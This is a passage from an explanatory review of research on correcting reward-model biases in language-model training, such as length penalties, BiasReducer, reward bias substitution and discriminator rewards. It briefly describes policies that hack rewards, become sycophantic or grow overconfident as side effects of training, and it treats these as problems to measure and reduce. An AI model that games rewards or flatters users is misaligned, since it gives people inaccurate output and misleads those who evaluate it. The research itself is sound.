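The researchers also used each version of the reward models to select preference pairs, then trained two language models on them with DPO. On pairs selected using GRM, CIRM raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on a chat benchmark from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. When the benchmark adjusted for length, the win rates were 37.5% without correction, 41.9% with CIRM and 44.5% with the penalty. So which correction looks better depends on whether the benchmark adjusts for length.

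The length penalty had side effects on the other model, Gemma-2-9B. Its answers to one set of questions averaged 1,194 characters, down from 1,323 before any DPO. They also contained more exclamation marks, 0.66 per answer compared with 0.50 after training with the uncorrected GRM. The number didn't rise with FsfairX, and the difference may be noise, but a check on length alone would miss this kind of change.

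### Choosing corrections for each dataset

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, let the choice of correction vary. Their method covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). It changes only the reward model's final layer, which multiplies the network's internal values by a list of weights, w, and adds up the results. For each feature, the method finds a direction C in those internal values that goes with the feature, then reduces the weights along it:

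w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

For example, if w = (3, 4) and C = (1, 0), setting λ to 1 gives (0, 4), which removes the feature's direction from the score, while 0.5 gives (1.5, 4), which removes half of it. The researchers choose the λ that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than two points.

For a new dataset, the method ranks the features by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much each edit would change the rewards. It then applies up to four edits. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models, along with the better of two methods that retrain the reward model.

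| Test | Original | Retrained | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 real votes on chatbot answers. In each pair, the longer answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the shorter one and has at least as much markdown, but the voter preferred the shorter one. The original reward models did far worse than chance on these pairs, and the edits brought them up to about chance.

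However, a program that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the more elaborate answer is also never the better one. So neither test can detect a reversal like the one in FsfairX, although the two-point limit on ordinary pairs gives some protection.

The results after training are more reassuring. The researchers trained two small models with GRPO, using either one of the original reward models or its edited version. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but averaged 285 with the edited one. An independent AI judge scored the answers' quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited version, and found less sycophancy with the edited version. Llama-3.2-3B's answers were also shorter and less sycophantic with the edited version than with the original, with no change in quality.

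### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The main experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ordinary chatbot requests with different length penalties. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on open trivia questions, where each model also stated its confidence in its answer.

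| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty succeeded when judged only by length and multiple-choice accuracy. But the gap between confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 24 points without the penalty to 43 points with the larger penalty, and confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so reinforcement learning in general was not the cause. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

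The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that removing one bias from the reward pushes the policy towards another feature that the reward still favours. Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedges such as "it may have been" because they take up space, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. The models that replaced banned character names with new favourites behaved similarly, although no one had changed a reward.

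The evidence for the shift towards confidence is weaker than the evidence that the penalty did harm. Stated confidence rose by only four points, while accuracy fell by fifteen, and the penalty might have reduced accuracy in some other way. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. They used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The effects of the smaller penalty were mostly within the margin of error.

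The experiment also tested factual answers rather than writing in requested styles. A model trained to write ghost stories might fail in an equivalent way, by learning to write shorter stories and filling them with metaphors, but no one has tested this.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

Researchers usually test a correction on a fixed collection of texts. If the corrected reward model no longer scores longer texts higher and its rankings still match people's, they conclude that the correction worked. But the policy will write new texts, and the mix of features in those texts depends on how the policy wrote before training.

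Suppose a reward model scores long descriptions 0.3 points higher than equally good short ones, and a policy starts out writing half its descriptions long and half short. Training with a KL penalty weight β of 0.1 would make about 95% of its descriptions long. If a length penalty exactly cancels the 0.3-point bonus, the share stays at 50%.

In the first policy, long and short descriptions are equally likely to be full of metaphors, so half of its output is metaphorical with or without the correction. In the second policy, all the short descriptions are full of metaphors and all the long ones are plain, so the correction raises the metaphorical share of its output from about 5% to 50%. The reward model, the correction and every score on the fixed test set are the same in both cases.

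*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this. It constructs four starting policies that have identical fixed-test results but different outcomes after correction. In the first case, the correction succeeds cleanly. In the second, it improves quality but also shifts another bias. In the third, it replaces the old bias with a new one, and in the fourth, it goes too far. Adding more texts or features to the fixed test doesn't help, and neither does knowing the true quality of every text in it, because the test still doesn't show what each policy will write.

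Accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves the rankings unchanged, so accuracy stays the same, but a policy trained on the halved rewards behaves as if β had doubled. A correction that shrinks the scores can therefore change the result of training without lowering accuracy.

Researchers can test a correction by training one policy with it and one without it, then comparing their outputs. Using each reward model to choose the best of many samples is a substitute that takes less compute. The comparison should cover true quality and every unwanted feature the researcher can think of, including those the correction did not target, because it cannot rule out shifts in features it leaves out. The study recommends including at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a starting model from a different family.

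In a second experiment, the researchers applied length regression to five reward models and had each choose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. The average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 over all the answers together, but within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The within-prompt correlation matters more here because selection compares answers to the same prompt. For three of the reward models, a preference for longer answers had become a preference for shorter ones.

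### What thirty published methods show

*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 published works on correcting reward biases. Five of the corrections lowered true quality in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only in the study's own tests. One of those two is a method for removing length bias proposed by Fein and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers. It improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models and made them worse for the fifth.

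Twelve others improved the trained model's outputs but did not report enough about the features they hadn't targeted. The remaining 13 either did not measure the correction's effect on the outputs or did not isolate it. None of the 30 therefore showed that it had removed one bias without shifting another, and none measured the confidence of the trained model's answers.

Falling short of a clean success doesn't mean a method failed, because even harmless changes in untargeted features count against it. Some of the twelve methods probably made the models better overall. But that isn't enough for a writer who wants a particular voice if the correction also made every story more confident or more sentimental.

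### Changing the signal instead

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tries to keep the mix of preferred features the same as in the original preference data, rather than starting by subtracting a named bias. It is meant for training in rounds, where the model writes new responses, a program picks the preferred ones and the model trains on the results. A small preference for, say, vividness can grow with each round until nearly every response is vivid.

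It first has GPT-4o guess which features decided each of 10,000 preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses. The features fall into five groups, including style and tone, with five options each. The style options are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. A classifier then learns to predict the right options for a new prompt, and a further step adjusts its predictions so that the overall mix matches the original one. If vividness decided 20% of the original preferences but the classifier assigns it to only 8% of new prompts, the adjustment raises its share to 20%.

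Another language model turns the chosen features into written instructions, which the policy receives with the prompt. The method raised the length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark by 7.66% over the model before preference training, 2.11% more than ordinary iterative DPO. It also reduced length bias, although Kim and colleagues hadn't set out to do that.

These gains are in general quality, but the approach suits requested styles better than a fixed penalty does because it links each feature to a request, as the reversed pairs for the log and the brochure do. Its weakness is that it preserves any confounding between features in the original ratings. If vivid responses got higher ratings mostly because they were long, GPT-4o may label the preferred feature as vividness, and training will continue to reward length as if it were vividness.

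Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, take the signal from human texts instead. They train the policy alongside a discriminator, a model that learns to distinguish human texts from the policy's. The policy gets one reward for completing the task, which a program can check, and another when the discriminator fails to identify the policy's output as model-written.

Because the discriminator keeps learning, nobody has to list the proxies in advance. If a policy starts to put goblins in every story, the discriminator can learn to treat them as a sign of machine writing, since human stories rarely contain them. The policy then loses reward until it uses them less. A fixed reward model would keep rewarding them. *POLARIS* also used human stories, but it had a fixed judge score them alongside the model's own.

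Damani and colleagues report that the method significantly improved win rates in story generation and made the stories more diverse and more human-like. In a simple test of reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly), it almost eliminated the hacking while keeping scores high. In software bug fixing, the policy solved as many problems as one trained with the checkable reward alone, but made smaller changes to the code.

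These experiments target human writing in general, not a requested style. To teach a model to write ships' logs, a researcher could give the discriminator real logs, each paired with a suitable prompt. But the discriminator might learn to recognise topics such as fog and trawlers instead of the style, a weakness authorship verifiers share. It would also need the prompt as input, or it would reward a convincing log entry when the user had asked for a brochure. Training can also be unstable because the policy and the discriminator keep changing in response to each other.

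### When the style needs the feature

A correction can also remove what the request calls for. A pastiche of a Victorian novel needs long sentences and unhurried description. With a penalty of 0.001 per character, a pastiche of 3,000 characters loses 1.8 points more than a brisk version of 1,200. To earn the same reward, the longer pastiche must be so much better that a judge would prefer it 86% of the time. A policy trained on this reward would learn to write shorter, brisker pastiches.

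*Reward Bias Substitution* distinguishes two causes of overcorrection. The correction may be too strong, or the feature being corrected for may carry real information about quality. A researcher can tell these apart by training with the correction at several fractions of its full strength. If a weaker version gives better results than no correction, the original was too strong. If none does, the feature was probably useful and weakening the correction won't help.

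For requested styles, the researcher would have to run this test separately for each kind of request, because a correction can be right on average but wrong for every kind. Suppose an extra 100 words should add 0.3 points to a pastiche's score and subtract 0.3 from a ship's log's, but the reward model adds 0.2 to both. Subtracting 0.2 points per extra 100 words from both scores reduces the reward for length to zero, which is the correct average for the two. But the pastiche then gets no credit for its extra length, and the log loses no points for padding.

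A correction that depends on the prompt would be

corrected reward = reward − [b(x) − v(x)] · length,

where x is the prompt, b(x) is what the reward model currently pays for length and v(x) is what the request justifies. In the example, the pastiche gains 0.1 points per 100 words and the log loses 0.5, which brings both to the right value. A real version would probably need a target range instead of a constant rate, since a pastiche can also be too long.

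The researcher can estimate b(x) by changing only the length of texts written for each kind of request and measuring how the reward changes. Estimating v(x) is harder because it can't be done from the reward model. It requires human texts of the requested kind, or readers who compare versions that differ only in length. A rare style may have too few of either.

BiasReducer adapts to a whole dataset rather than to each prompt, and it selects its edits without using data on which responses people preferred. If rewards in a collection of pastiches depended strongly on length, it could select length for removal even where readers wanted long responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* instead describes ALBM, a method that scores length separately from the rest of the response and learns from preferences how much length should count for each prompt. In one training run, an AI judge preferred the policy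 trained with ALBM in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy in 28%. The ALBM policy's answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens compared with 261. The comparison covered ordinary questions, so it is unknown whether ALBM would let a pastiche run long while keeping a ship's log short.
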